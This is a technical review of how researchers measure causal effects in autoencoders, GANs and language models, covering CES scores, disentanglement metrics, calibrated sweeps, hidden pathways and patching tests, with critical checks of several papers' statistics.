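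Using the encoder to measure the output avoids labelling data and training a separate measuring tool, but it misses any changes that the encoder ignores. The table also combines how a dimension responds to the input with how it controls the output. The 0.21 for dimension 20 and shape means that the dimension's value varies somewhat when only the shape varies, and that the encoder can detect changes of that size in the output. The decoder may still draw changes in dimension 20 as changes in scale. Measuring shape directly in the decoded images would show whether the dimension controls shape.

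Leeb and colleagues summarise their table in a causal disentanglement score. They add up the largest entry for each dimension, divide by the sum of all entries, and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. For z₁ and z₂ in the earlier example, the share is (1.2 + 0.3)/1.7 = 0.88. The lowest possible share with two factors is 0.5, so 0.88 rescales to 0.76. When they raised β from 1 to 8 on 3DShapes, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.71 with 12 latent dimensions and from 0.52 to 0.78 with 24. By this score, which is computed by running the decoder, a heavier KL penalty concentrated each dimension's effect more on a single factor.

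### Ninety trained models

Roy and colleagues asked whether this exclusivity comes with weaker effects. They trained six architectures on five datasets from three random starting points each, for 90 runs in total. The architectures were the standard VAE, a β-VAE with β = 4, the FactorVAE, the β-TCVAE, a version of the DIP-VAE, and the VQ-VAE. The VQ-VAE takes its latent values from a fixed list and hardly responds to continuous sweeps. The datasets were dSprites, 3DShapes, MPI3D (images of a robot arm), CelebA (photographs of celebrities), and SmallNORB (photographs of toys). Each model had ten latent dimensions and trained for 30 passes through its data.

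They averaged CES over a model's ten dimensions and compared it with Eastwood and Williams's feature-importance score, which many papers call DCI disentanglement. On dSprites, the β-VAE had a CES of 5.024, compared with 8.231 for the standard VAE, and a mean feature-importance score of 0.305, compared with 0.100. The β-VAE's three runs ranged from 0.157 to 0.471 on feature importance, so the middle run must have scored about 0.287. All three scored above the standard VAE's average, so the direction of the difference is fairly convincing, but three runs are too few to estimate its size well. The paper's confidence intervals don't help, because they extend two standard deviations either side of the mean for the standard VAE and only one for the β-VAE.

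Changing β in a single model on dSprites produced a similar pattern:

| β | CES | Feature importance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.115 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 7.033 | 0.137 |
| 4 | 4.759 | 0.471 |
| 8 | 3.673 | 0.384 |
| 16 | 3.067 | 0.573 |

CES falls with each increase in β. The feature-importance score mostly rises, but it drops between β = 4 and β = 8. Roy and colleagues attribute the drop to a conflict at intermediate values of β between keeping dimensions and suppressing them. Chance is a simpler explanation, because the sweep used only one starting point per setting, and its score of 0.471 at β = 4 matches the highest of the three β-VAE runs. If we replace that score with the average of the three runs, 0.305, the feature-importance score rises at every step.

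For the FactorVAE, they varied γ, the weight of its penalty on statistical dependence between dimensions, from 10 to 80. CES stayed between 7.646 and 7.676, and the feature-importance score between 0.130 and 0.138, which is too little variation to test for a trade-off. They suspect that the network supplying the penalty stops giving a useful training signal early on.

### Does every dataset show the trade-off?

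Within each dataset, Roy and colleagues calculated the correlation between CES and the feature-importance score across the architectures, leaving out the VQ-VAE. That gives at most five points per dataset. We can calculate approximate 95 per cent intervals for five points with Fisher's transformation, a standard method that is rough for samples this small:

| Dataset | Correlation | Approximate 95 per cent interval |
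|---|---|---|
| dSprites | −0.947 | −1.00 to −0.39 |
| 3DShapes | −0.977 | −1.00 to −0.69 |
| CelebA | 0.184 (not significant) | −0.83 to 0.92 |
| SmallNORB | 0.492 (not significant) | −0.69 to 0.96 |
| MPI3D | no usable score | none |

The paper's p-value for 3DShapes matches a calculation with four models instead of five, which would make the interval −1.00 to −0.26. On MPI3D, the feature-importance calculation produced infinite values for several models because some of their dimensions had collapsed.

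However, Roy and colleagues claim in their conclusion that models with better disentanglement had lower CES in every dataset they tested. Their results support this for dSprites and 3DShapes. The correlations for CelebA and SmallNORB are positive, with intervals so wide that the data could fit a strong trade-off, no relationship or a strong relationship in the other direction. The standard VAE is a counterexample on CelebA. It had the highest feature-importance score, 0.099, but its CES of about 15.9 was higher than the FactorVAE's, which was 14.4 in the run they list.

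Even where the correlation is strong, it does not show that separating the factors weakens the dimensions that carry them. Average CES gives all ten dimensions equal weight, while the feature-importance score gives little weight to dimensions that don't help predict the factors. Suppose one model has ten dimensions with a CES of 8 each, and another has five dimensions with a CES of 8 and five that do nothing. The second model's average CES is 4, although the dimensions it uses are just as strong. If each of its five active dimensions carries one factor, it will also have the better feature-importance score.

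The results for individual dimensions suggest that something like this accounts for part of the difference on dSprites. CES ranged from 4.60 for the weakest dimension to 10.49 for the strongest in one standard VAE, and from 1.06 to 8.40 in a β-VAE from the same starting point. The β-VAE's strongest dimension was therefore 20 per cent weaker than the standard VAE's, and its weakest was 77 per cent weaker. Roy and colleagues count a dimension as active if its CES is above 1. By that rule the β-VAE uses all ten dimensions on dSprites, though the weakest is only just above the threshold and the text describes three to five of them as suppressed. Comparing only the dimensions that control some factor, with a table like the one for z₁ and z₂, would show how much strength those dimensions lose.

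Poor reconstruction can also lower CES. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* found that CES fell as reconstruction error rose across 75 models, mostly trained on tabular data, with a correlation of −0.886. A low CES may therefore mean that a model has learned little about its data. The study measured CES as an average absolute change and adjusted the sweep to each dimension's spread, so its values are on a different scale. On dSprites, its β-VAE had a CES of 0.133 and its standard VAE 0.168. Poor reconstruction is unlikely to be the main reason for the β-VAE's lower CES, because the two models' reconstruction errors differed by only 6 per cent.

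### The opposite result in the earlier version

In May 2025, Roy had reported that stronger effects went together with better disentanglement:

| Model | CES | Disentanglement score | Circuit modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | 3.99 | 0.064 | 0.051 |
| β-VAE | 3.43 | 0.051 | 0.438 |
| FactorVAE | 4.59 | 0.084 | 0.274 |

Circuit modularity measures how much the patterns of activation changes differ between factors, here in the layer that outputs the latent means. Roy called it a paradox that the β-VAE had the highest modularity but the lowest disentanglement score, and concluded that a model needs both separate circuits and strong effects. He supported this by reporting that modularity multiplied by CES had a correlation of 0.94 with disentanglement, higher than either measure by itself. But the averages in the table give products of 0.20, 1.50 and 1.26, which have a correlation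 of −0.03 with the disentanglement scores, compared with 0.99 for CES by itself. Roy may have calculated his figure from other data, but even a correct correlation across three models would be weak evidence.

The later study differs in several ways that might explain the reversal. The May version compared three architectures on dSprites and a synthetic dataset, but Roy did not say which dataset these averages came from or report any repeat runs. The May models trained for 50 passes in batches of 64 images, while the later ones trained for 30 passes in batches of 512. The later study also lowered γ for the FactorVAE from 40 to 10 because training had become unstable.

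The definition of CES changed as well. The May version averages the distance ‖D(z with zᵢ = v) − D(z)‖, and the later version averages its square. For the moving sprite, the value is 20 under the old definition and 400 under the new one. Squaring gives more weight to large changes, so it can reverse the ranking of two models. A model with two distances of 4 has a higher average than one with distances of 1 and 6 (4 against 3.5), but a lower average square (16 against 18.5).

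This probably didn't happen here. If we sort each model's ten CES values in the May version from highest to lowest, the FactorVAE has the higher value at every rank, from 5.39 against 4.98 at the top to 3.88 against 2.26 at the bottom. Its values would still be higher after squaring. The later study also may not have used squares, since its limitations section describes the unsquared distance. A specificity of 0.19 corresponds to about 190 changed pixels. If 8.2 were the total squared change, each of these pixels would have changed by only about 0.2, which is small for a sweep from −3 to 3. If 8.2 is the unsquared distance, each changed by about 0.6.

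The change in γ is also an unlikely cause, because CES in the later sweep was almost the same at γ = 40 as at γ = 10. The remaining possible causes are the length of training, the batch size, the dataset and the random starting points, and no experiment in either version separates their effects. The difference between the two architectures may also be small. For the later study's first starting point on dSprites, one table lists a CES of 7.861 for the standard VAE and 7.867 for the FactorVAE, while the sweeps give 8.115 and 7.676. Neither version offers good evidence that the FactorVAE's dimensions generally have stronger or weaker effects than those of a standard VAE.

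### Building causal links into a model

All these tests set one latent value and leave the others unchanged. That suits dSprites, where size and position don't affect each other, but many factors affect others. In a picture of a pendulum and a lamp, the angle of the pendulum and the angle of the light determine the shadow's position and length. If an ordinary VAE had a separate latent dimension for each of these four properties, changing only the pendulum's angle would leave its shadow in the wrong place.

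Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *CausalVAE*, therefore train a VAE with causal links between its latent dimensions. The encoder first produces an independent noise value ε for each labelled concept. A causal layer then calculates the concepts' values:

z = Aᵀz + ε, which gives z = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ε

Each entry Aⱼᵢ of the matrix A is how strongly concept j affects concept i, and I is the identity matrix. Training penalises cycles in A so that no concept indirectly causes itself. A further layer recalculates each concept from its causes, using a mildly non-linear function, before the decoder generates the image. Setting a concept in this layer also changes the concepts that depend on it.

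For example, suppose smiling has the value s = ε₁ and mouth opening has the value m = 0.8s + ε₂. If ε₁ = 0.5 and ε₂ = 0.1, both values are 0.5. Then do(s = 2) raises m to 1.7, because a wider smile opens the mouth, while do(m = 2) opens the mouth but leaves s at 0.5.

This model needs labels during training, unlike the models that Roy and colleagues tested. The labels help to rule out rotated or otherwise mixed latent dimensions. The loss pulls each latent value towards the label of its concept, and A must also predict the labels from one another.

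Yang and colleagues tested the model on generated pictures of a pendulum and on CelebA. When they set the latent value for the pendulum's angle to 0 in several images, the pendulum took nearly the same angle in all of them, and the shadow's position and length changed as the laws of optics require. A comparison model that had the labels but no causal layer sometimes produced no visible change when they set the value for an effect such as the shadow. On CelebA, setting the smile also changed whether the mouth was open, but setting the mouth did not change the smile.

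They judged these outcomes by looking at the images. The scores they report test prediction instead, by measuring how much information a latent value gives about its label. On the pendulum data, the average was 95.1 per cent for CausalVAE, 93.8 for the comparison model with labels and 22.6 for a β-VAE without them. On a second synthetic dataset, of a ball in a container of water, the comparison model scored 75.5 and CausalVAE 72.1. These scores suggest that most of the match between latent values and concepts comes from the labels, not the causal layer.

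Part of the CelebA result also follows from the design. Once A contains an effect of smiling on the mouth and no effect of the mouth on smiling, setting the mouth cannot change the latent value for the smile. The decoder could still have drawn a smile whenever the mouth value was high, so the images test whether it uses the two values separately. But they cannot confirm that smiling causes open mouths in real faces.

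With the causal layer, a good table of latent dimensions and factors can also have more than one large entry per dimension. In the numerical example, setting the smile should change both the smile and the mouth, but a score that rewards one large entry per dimension would wrongly penalise this. To learn how the decoder uses the smile value by itself, a researcher has to set that value while keeping the mouth value unchanged.

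## Interventions that take the model outside its usual range

A decoder produces an image from any vector, including vectors unlike those it received in training. Suppose the encoder gives a dimension only values between −1 and 1, and over that range the decoder moves the heart up to 10 pixels to either side. Training puts no constraint on what the decoder does at 3, so it might draw two faint hearts there or turn the background grey. A grey background would change thousands of pixels and give the dimension a high CES for an effect that never occurs when the model runs normally. In a sweep over the whole numbers from −3 to 3, four of the seven values would lie outside the usual range.

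Interventions are useful for separating things that normally occur together, so researchers can't avoid unusual states altogether. For example, forcing grey hair on all 100 people in the portraits produced combinations that were rare in the data. Researchers need to know whether an unusual state makes the network work differently than it normally does.

### Scaling the sweep to each dimension

Roy and colleagues used the same sweep from −3 to 3 for every dimension of their image models. In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, their March 2026 study of tabular data, they scaled it to each dimension instead:

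v = μ + σₑt

Here μ is the dimension's mean, t takes 51 evenly spaced values from −3 to 3, and σₑ is an effective standard deviation. σₑ is whichever is larger, the spread of the encoder's means across the dataset or the typical width of the encoder's distribution for a single input.

They motivate the change with a dimension whose posterior variance is about 0.01. Its standard deviation is √0.01 = 0.1, so a fixed sweep that reaches 3 would test it 30 standard deviations from a mean of 0. They give the distance as 300 standard deviations, which is 3 divided by the variance.

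Even 30 exaggerates the problem, because the 0.1 describes the encoder's uncertainty about one input. Other inputs have other means, and the decoder receives all of them in training. If all the values together match the unit-variance prior, then

variance of the means + average posterior variance = 1

With a posterior variance of 0.01, the means have a variance of 0.99, and a value of 3 is only three standard deviations from the centre of the values the decoder has received. One of the two terms in the equation must be at least 0.5, so σₑ is at least about √0.5, or 0.71. For a decoder that responds linearly, the correction therefore lowers CES by at most 29 per cent.

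The study instead gives 0.1 as a common value of σₑ under strong KL regularisation, which would make the fixed sweep overstate CES tenfold. But the KL term penalises such small values. If the means have a standard deviation of 0.1 and so does each distribution, the average KL is ½(0.01 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1), or 1.8 nats. If the encoder multiplied the means and standard deviations by 7 and the decoder divided its inputs by 7, the reconstructions would stay the same and the KL would fall to 0.35 nats.

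The correction can matter more when the values don't match the prior, for example in an autoencoder trained with little or no KL penalty, or in a model whose training stopped early. It also matters for neurons, which have no prior to keep their spread near 1. The bound of 0.71 is approximate because the study uses a geometric mean for the typical width, which a few very narrow distributions can pull down. If 80 per cent of inputs had a width of 1 and the rest a width of 0.01, σₑ could be as low as 0.45.

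Calibrated sweeps also include unusual values. Of the 51 values of t, 18 (35 per cent) lie beyond 2 or −2, compared with about 5 per cent of draws from a normal distribution. Read literally, the formula also centres each sweep on the input's own mean, so an input with a mean of 2 in a dimension with σₑ = 1 would reach 5, further out than the fixed sweep went. The study proves that calibration multiplies CES by σₑ, but the proof assumes a linear decoder, which behaves the same way at any distance. The proof therefore describes a change of units and doesn't show that the new sweep avoids distorted outputs.

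### Ordinary values in unusual combinations

Scaling each dimension separately also misses unusual combinations. Suppose a VAE trained on employee records stores age in z₁ and years of work in z₂. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. (The KL term discourages such correlations but doesn't rule them out.) A value of 2 for age is fairly ordinary, and so is −2 for years of work, but together they describe an old employee with almost no experience. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre in standard deviations, allowing for the correlation ρ:

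√((z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)) = √((4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19) ≈ 8.9

The pair (2, 2) has a distance of only about 2.1. Sweeping z₂ alone from there takes us to (2, −2) without leaving the range that calibration allows. We could restrict z₂ to between 0.5 and 3.1, which is within three standard deviations of its average when z₁ = 2. But then we couldn't find out what the decoder does with an old, inexperienced employee, and we would learn less about the two dimensions' separate effects.

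Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that replacing single coordinates of one natural vector with those of another will, if researchers try enough pairs, produce a vector outside almost any set of natural vectors. For example, if the natural vectors fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre. The only exception is a box with sides parallel to the axes, where every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others. Horizontal and vertical position in dSprites fill such a box, but the same positions measured along the diagonals fill a diamond, and combining coordinates from two of its corners can give a point outside it. A model's rotated twin can therefore be harder to test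 one dimension at a time.

### Weak effects in 75 trained models

The March 2026 study applied the calibrated CES to all the architectures from the image study except the VQ-VAE, five in total. It trained them on 49,000 dSprites images and four tables: Adult Income (31,655 training rows on people's work, education and finances), Credit Default (21,000), Bank Marketing (28,831) and Wine Quality (4,547). Training each architecture on each dataset from three random starting points makes 15 runs per architecture and 75 in total, although the abstract gives 75 per architecture. All models had ten latent dimensions and fully connected layers, and trained for up to 200 passes through the data.

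The β-VAE had much weaker effects on the tables than on dSprites:

| Dataset | CES, β-VAE | CES, standard VAE | Reconstruction error, β-VAE | Reconstruction error, standard VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.0003 | 0.078 | 0.951 | 0.477 |
| Credit Default | 0.087 | 0.160 | 0.523 | 0.246 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.791 | 0.297 |
| Wine Quality | 0.056 | 0.173 | 0.867 | 0.361 |
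| dSprites | 0.133 | 0.168 | 0.260 | 0.246 |

On Adult Income, its CES was 260 times lower than the standard VAE's. The reconstruction error had a standard deviation of 0.000 across the three runs, as expected if each decoder had learned to give almost the same output for every row. If so, the low CES is correct, because setting a latent dimension barely changes the output. Calibration can't have caused the low CES, because a collapsed dimension has a width of 1 and gets almost the same sweep as before.

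Across the 75 models, CES and reconstruction error have a correlation of −0.886, so a linear fit on reconstruction error accounts for about 78 per cent of the variance in CES. Reconstruction error may be a confound. If so, comparing CES between architectures would mostly show which of them fitted the data better, and little about how they organise their latent dimensions.

*Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* argues for a second reading, in which poor reconstruction is the mechanism. A heavy KL penalty limits what the latent dimensions can carry, so the model reconstructs its inputs badly, and setting a dimension has little effect because the decoder has barely learned to use it. As evidence, the study cites three architectures that had reconstruction errors of about 0.25 on Credit Default but CES ranging from 0.157 to 0.183. The DIP-VAE had the highest CES of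 the three despite a slightly larger error. The ranking of the architectures also stayed the same after the study removed the part of CES predicted by a linear fit to reconstruction error, although the differences shrank.

Another of the study's arguments relies on nine significant differences in CES that it wrongly attributes to dSprites, where all architectures had similar errors. The tests that found those differences pool all five datasets. With three runs per architecture, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test the study used cannot give a p-value below 0.25 for dSprites alone.

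Part of the correlation also follows from arithmetic. When columns are scaled to a variance of 1, an optimal decoder's output variance is 1 minus its mean squared error. On Wine Quality, that gives 0.639 for the standard VAE and 0.133 for the β-VAE, so the β-VAE's output changes should typically be √(0.133/0.639), or 46 per cent, of the size of the standard VAE's. Its CES was 32 per cent of the standard VAE's. If the β-VAE also spread its smaller variance over half as many dimensions, the ten-dimension average would fall by a further factor of √0.5, which would explain the rest of the difference.

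A large reconstruction error and a low CES both occur when the output hardly varies with the latent vector, so neither need cause the other. A strong KL penalty can produce such a model. To learn whether the β-VAE also organises its dimensions differently, researchers would need to compare models with different values of β but similar reconstruction errors. The study tested only β = 4. It recommends that future work report reconstruction error alongside CES.

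The paper also claims that researchers can compare CES between tables and images without any conditions, because the CES formula doesn't depend on how they group the features. But the formula depends on the scale of the outputs. A dSprites pixel can change by at most 1, while a standardised column can change by several units. The higher average CES on dSprites (0.150, versus 0.113 on the tables) is therefore hard to interpret.

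### Encoding the altered output again

For the 3DShapes table, Leeb and colleagues decoded an altered vector and encoded the result. They call the new vector the latent response. Comparing it with the altered one can also show how much of an intervention survives.

The method relies on the noise added during VAE training. For each image, the decoder receives many vectors s + u, where s is the encoder's mean and u is noise. It has to produce the same image from all of them, so it learns to ignore u. If the encoder recognises the decoded image, it returns a vector close to s, without the noise. A change added by a researcher should disappear in the same way if the decoder treats it as noise. The method becomes less accurate if the model reconstructs badly or the decoder hasn't fully learned to ignore the noise.

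Suppose a model stores an object's hue on a circle in two dimensions, so that every natural image has z₁² + z₂² = 1. If we take an image at (1, 0) and set z₂ to 1, we get (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The decoder might draw the hue halfway between those at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the encoder would then return (0.71, 0.71). The encoded z₂ reflects 71 per cent of the change we made, and z₁ has fallen by 0.29 although we did not change it. Leeb and colleagues suggest treating two dimensions as one variable when each responds to interventions on the other in this way.

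They tested this on points from a double helix, two intertwined spirals in three dimensions, which a VAE compressed to two latent dimensions. At many positions in the latent space, they calculated the difference between the response and the original vector. The places where neighbouring responses converged traced the learned spirals. The size of the difference alone could not identify the natural values, because it was also close to zero in places between them, where the responses diverged. When they followed a straight line between two encoded points, the decoded path jumped from one spiral to the other twice. A path that stayed where the responses converged followed the spirals much more closely.

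In the 24-dimensional model trained on 3DShapes, dimensions 16 and 22 together stored the colour of the floor. The encoded images formed ten clusters, one per colour, and the responses converged on ten points. The decoder still produced sensible images for values well outside the clusters. In dimensions 13 and 14, by contrast, a straight path between two natural vectors produced blurred, unrealistic shadows in the middle, which a path along the converging responses avoided.

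However, the encoder can assign an ordinary vector to a strange image because it was not trained to flag images unlike its data, so researchers should also look at the decoded images. Leeb and colleagues note that the maps require a lot of computation for large latent spaces and miss structure that isn't aligned with the axes. Their experiments used small benchmark datasets.

### Latent values that snap to a codebook

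In a VQ-VAE, a step called the quantizer removes small changes to the encoder's output. It replaces the encoder's vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, the codebook, and the decoder receives only that entry. If an altered vector is still nearest to the same entry, the image does not change.

Quantization can undo even a large change to one coordinate. Suppose the codebook contains A = (0, 0) and B = (1, 4), and the encoder produces (0, 0). If we set the first coordinate to v, the squared distance is v² to A and (v − 1)² + 16 to B, so B is nearer only when v is above 8.5. Every value in a sweep from −3 to 3 is therefore quantized to A, and the CES is 0, although replacing A with B might turn a square into a heart.

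Roy and colleagues found a CES of 0.166 for the VQ-VAE on dSprites, compared with 8.231 for the standard VAE. One of the VQ-VAE's ten dimensions had a CES of 1.12, and none of the others exceeded 0.19. Yet the VQ-VAE had the lowest reconstruction loss of the six architectures, so its decoder must have been using the latent values. Roy and colleagues conclude that the quantizer absorbs the changes made to those values. Elsewhere they suggest that the codebook concentrates its information in the one active dimension, but CES cannot support that claim because absorption would produce the same result.

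The paper also describes the VQ-VAE's CES as nearly zero on every dataset. On 3DShapes, however, it was 9.424, or 41 per cent of the standard VAE's 22.848, and all ten dimensions counted as active. Whether quantization cancels an intervention depends on where the codebook entries lie relative to the encoded vectors, which can differ between datasets.

The specificity scores on dSprites are another sign that the test has failed. They exceeded 200,000, compared with about 0.19 for the other models. A score that high requires an entropy of almost exactly zero, so either a single pixel accounts for nearly all the change or, perhaps more often, no pixel changes and the code counts the entropy as zero. Roy and colleagues attribute the scores to changes confined to extremely small regions, but two pixels that change equally would score only 1/ln 2, or 1.44.

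As a remedy, they propose swapping one codebook entry for another and measuring how the image changes. The decoder would still receive only entries it was trained on, although the swap might combine entries that never otherwise occur together. They leave this test for future work.

### Hidden pathways

Researchers who alter activations inside language models face the same problem, and some of the altered activations lie far from anything the network normally produces. Grant and colleagues examined three common methods:

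- adding the average difference between two classes of activations
- replacing activations with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes them with a small number of active features
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a change of variables, like the one that recovered position from the rotated latent dimensions, and swaps one variable's value between two runs.

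With all three, the altered activations differed from the natural ones by more than natural activations differ among themselves.

Taking the model outside its usual range is sometimes harmless. In the earlier example, where the width of the heart was 20a + 0b, the next layer gives neuron b a weight of 0, so we can set b to any value without affecting the output. An intervention becomes harmful when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output after the intervention.

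They construct a small network to show this. It has three hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative, and it assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. There are two natural inputs in class A and two in class B. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes to each class B input:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
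|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first input, altered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second input, altered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network assigns both altered inputs to class A, but it does so for the first through unit 3, which no natural input activates. A researcher who looked only at the assigned class would wrongly conclude that the intervention had reproduced the network's normal way of recognising class A.

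Grant and colleagues write that the intervention succeeds only by activating the hidden pathway. This is true of the first altered input, but the second succeeds through unit 1, as one of the natural inputs does. As confirmation, they report that the effect disappears when they move the altered activation to the nearest point between the two natural class A inputs. That point is the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units output zero and the network doesn't assign class A, so the move would have removed the effect whichever unit had produced it.

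A hidden pathway can also cause a change that appears only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context value c can change the answer to a third class, C. For natural inputs, this happens only when c is above 1.25. After the intervention has activated unit 3, it happens whenever c is above 0.75. Experiments that only used lower values of c would not reveal the change. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in several contexts, but acknowledge that nobody can test them all.

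Their remedy adds a penalty to DAS training. For each altered activation, they average natural activations that have the variable values the intervention was meant to produce, and penalise the distance from that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small weights on this penalty brought the altered activations closer to the natural ones without lowering the accuracy of the interventions. On an artificial task with ten classes, replacing the usual objective with a version of the penalty reduced the distance between the altered and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99 per cent in both cases. It also improved results on classes left out of training. However, the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful differences, and even a small remaining difference could activate a hidden pathway.

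### Right answers from planted pathways

To test whether distance from natural activations is a useful warning sign, researchers need to know which interventions succeed for the wrong reason, and in a real network nobody knows this. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models (GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B). Each pathway contained units with thresholds above the highest value that any test prompt produced, so the units stayed at zero in normal use but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathway off and repeated the intervention to see whether its success depended on the pathway.

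The study tested the model on two tasks. In one, the model chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after a phrase about, for example, a king. The study ran about 1.4 million interventions and measured how well different warning signs separated successes that depended on a planted pathway from genuine ones. The score is the probability that a sign ranks a randomly chosen success that depended on the planted pathway above a genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5.

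Two common measures of distance at the point of intervention scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task. Interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway were closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often requires a larger one.

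A test further along the network did better. It repeats the intervention while keeping each later neuron within the range it has on natural inputs that lead to the same answer. It then measures the drop in the model's preference for that answer, divided by the model's typical preference on natural prompts. If the preference is 3 after the intervention and 0.5 with the neurons restricted, and 2.5 is typical, the result is (3 − 0.5)/2.5 = 1. The result was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges.

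They also planted pathways that changed 128 neurons at once. Each neuron stayed within its natural range, and only the combination of values was unusual. The test's score then fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Comparing the combinations of neuron values with similar natural combinations raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.48, no better than guessing.

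Methods that search for a successful intervention are especially likely to find such pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that visibly affected individual neurons, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unusual activity in later layers reduced this share from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, and the success rate fell from 94 to 98 per cent to 87 to 89 per cent. When they prevented DAS from using the directions that carried the genuine signal, the penalty reduced the number of false successes, but at least 92 per cent of those that remained still relied on the planted pathway.

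Planted pathways show that interventions can succeed through the wrong mechanism, but they show little about how often this happens. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of the successes from standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. The exception was DAS in Qwen2.5-7B when it could not use the main directions. About 30 per cent of its successes on the verb task showed this dependence, although Liu and Chen cannot confirm that the model reached those answers by a mechanism it doesn't normally use. In the models with planted pathways, their test for this dependence caught between 80 and 94 per cent of the wrong-mechanism successes that pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that relied on unusual combinations of activations. The low figures for the unmodified models therefore don't establish how often ordinary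 interventions succeed through combinations that never occur naturally.

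## Switching units off and on: necessity, sufficiency and compensation

Sweeping a unit through many values shows how the output varies with it. Simpler tests only switch the unit off or on. A unit is necessary for a factor if removing the unit's contribution makes the factor disappear from the output. It is sufficient if adding that contribution to a run that lacks it makes the factor appear.

Mueller and colleagues ground causal work on neural networks in the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 definition. An event E causally depends on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. Both conditions must hold, but according to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), most methods for finding circuits (sets of components that together produce a behaviour) rely on removing components.

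Researchers can use patching to run both tests with the same pair of inputs. Copying a unit's value from the perturbed run into the clean run removes the unit's clean contribution, and copying its clean value into the perturbed run restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call these noising and denoising, and warn that their results are usually not symmetric.

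### Two units with a shared job

Suppose units a and b are both 0 when an image contains no tree and both 1 when it does. A later layer draws the tree at a strength that is either the larger of the two values or their product:

| State of the units | a | b | Larger of a and b | Product of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a removed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
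| a supplied | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the output is the larger of the two units' values, removing either unit does nothing and supplying either is enough to produce the tree. If the output is their product, removing either unit destroys the tree and supplying either alone does nothing. Only removing units would therefore miss both units in the first network, and only supplying them would miss both in the second. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* calls these arrangements OR and AND gates, and adds a third, the ADDER, in which each unit contributes a share of the output, so either test detects its units.

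Switching units off and on one at a time can still miss units that matter. Suppose a model draws a tree whenever units a and b are both on, or units c and d are both on. If all four start on, switching off a doesn't remove the tree, because c and d are still on. If all four start off, switching on a doesn't produce a tree, because b is still off. The same is true of b, c and d, so a researcher relying on these tests would wrongly conclude that none of the four units affects whether a tree appears.

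Testing groups of units would reveal the mechanism, but n units have 2ⁿ subsets. Ten latent dimensions have 1,024 subsets, which is manageable, while a layer with 512 channels has about 10¹⁵⁴. Testing only pairs would reduce that to 130,816, but it would miss some mechanisms that involve three units. For example, if the output is the largest of three units that each equal 1, it stays at 1 when any two are switched off.

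Sufficiency also depends on how late in the network a unit lies. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Supplying the neuron's clean value alone restores the answer, because that value already reflects the earlier steps of the clean run. Supplying only the head's clean value does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. So a unit that passes the sufficiency test may be only the last step of a long computation.

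### Objects in a GAN

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, applied both tests to groups of channels in GANs that generate scenes such as churches, bedrooms and conference rooms. They began by looking for channels whose activity coincides with an object. For each channel, they enlarged its map of responses to the size of the image and marked the pixels above a threshold. A segmentation network, which labels each pixel with the kind of object it belongs to, marked the object's pixels. The match between the two areas is the intersection over union:

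IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one area)

If a channel marks 100 pixels, a table covers 120 and they share 60, the intersection over union (IoU) is 60/160, or 0.375. Bau and colleagues computed the IoU over 1,000 images and found one channel in a dining-room generator that matched tables of many colours and shapes with an IoU of 0.34. They counted a channel as matching an object if the IoU was above 0.05 and the channel classified more than 75 per cent of pixels correctly. These matches showed that a channel could predict where an object appears, but did not yet show that it controls the object.

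They then intervened on sets of channels at chosen locations. Ablation forces the channels to 0. Insertion forces each to a constant k, its average value at places where the object is present. The average causal effect of a set U on an object class c is

ACE = (average presence of c after insertion) − (average presence of c after ablation)

Suppose trees normally cover 20 per cent of the pixels, but 50 per cent after insertion and 5 per cent after ablation. The ACE is the difference between the last two figures, 0.45. Bau and colleagues divide this by the normal coverage, which gives 2.25, so that rare and common objects can be compared.

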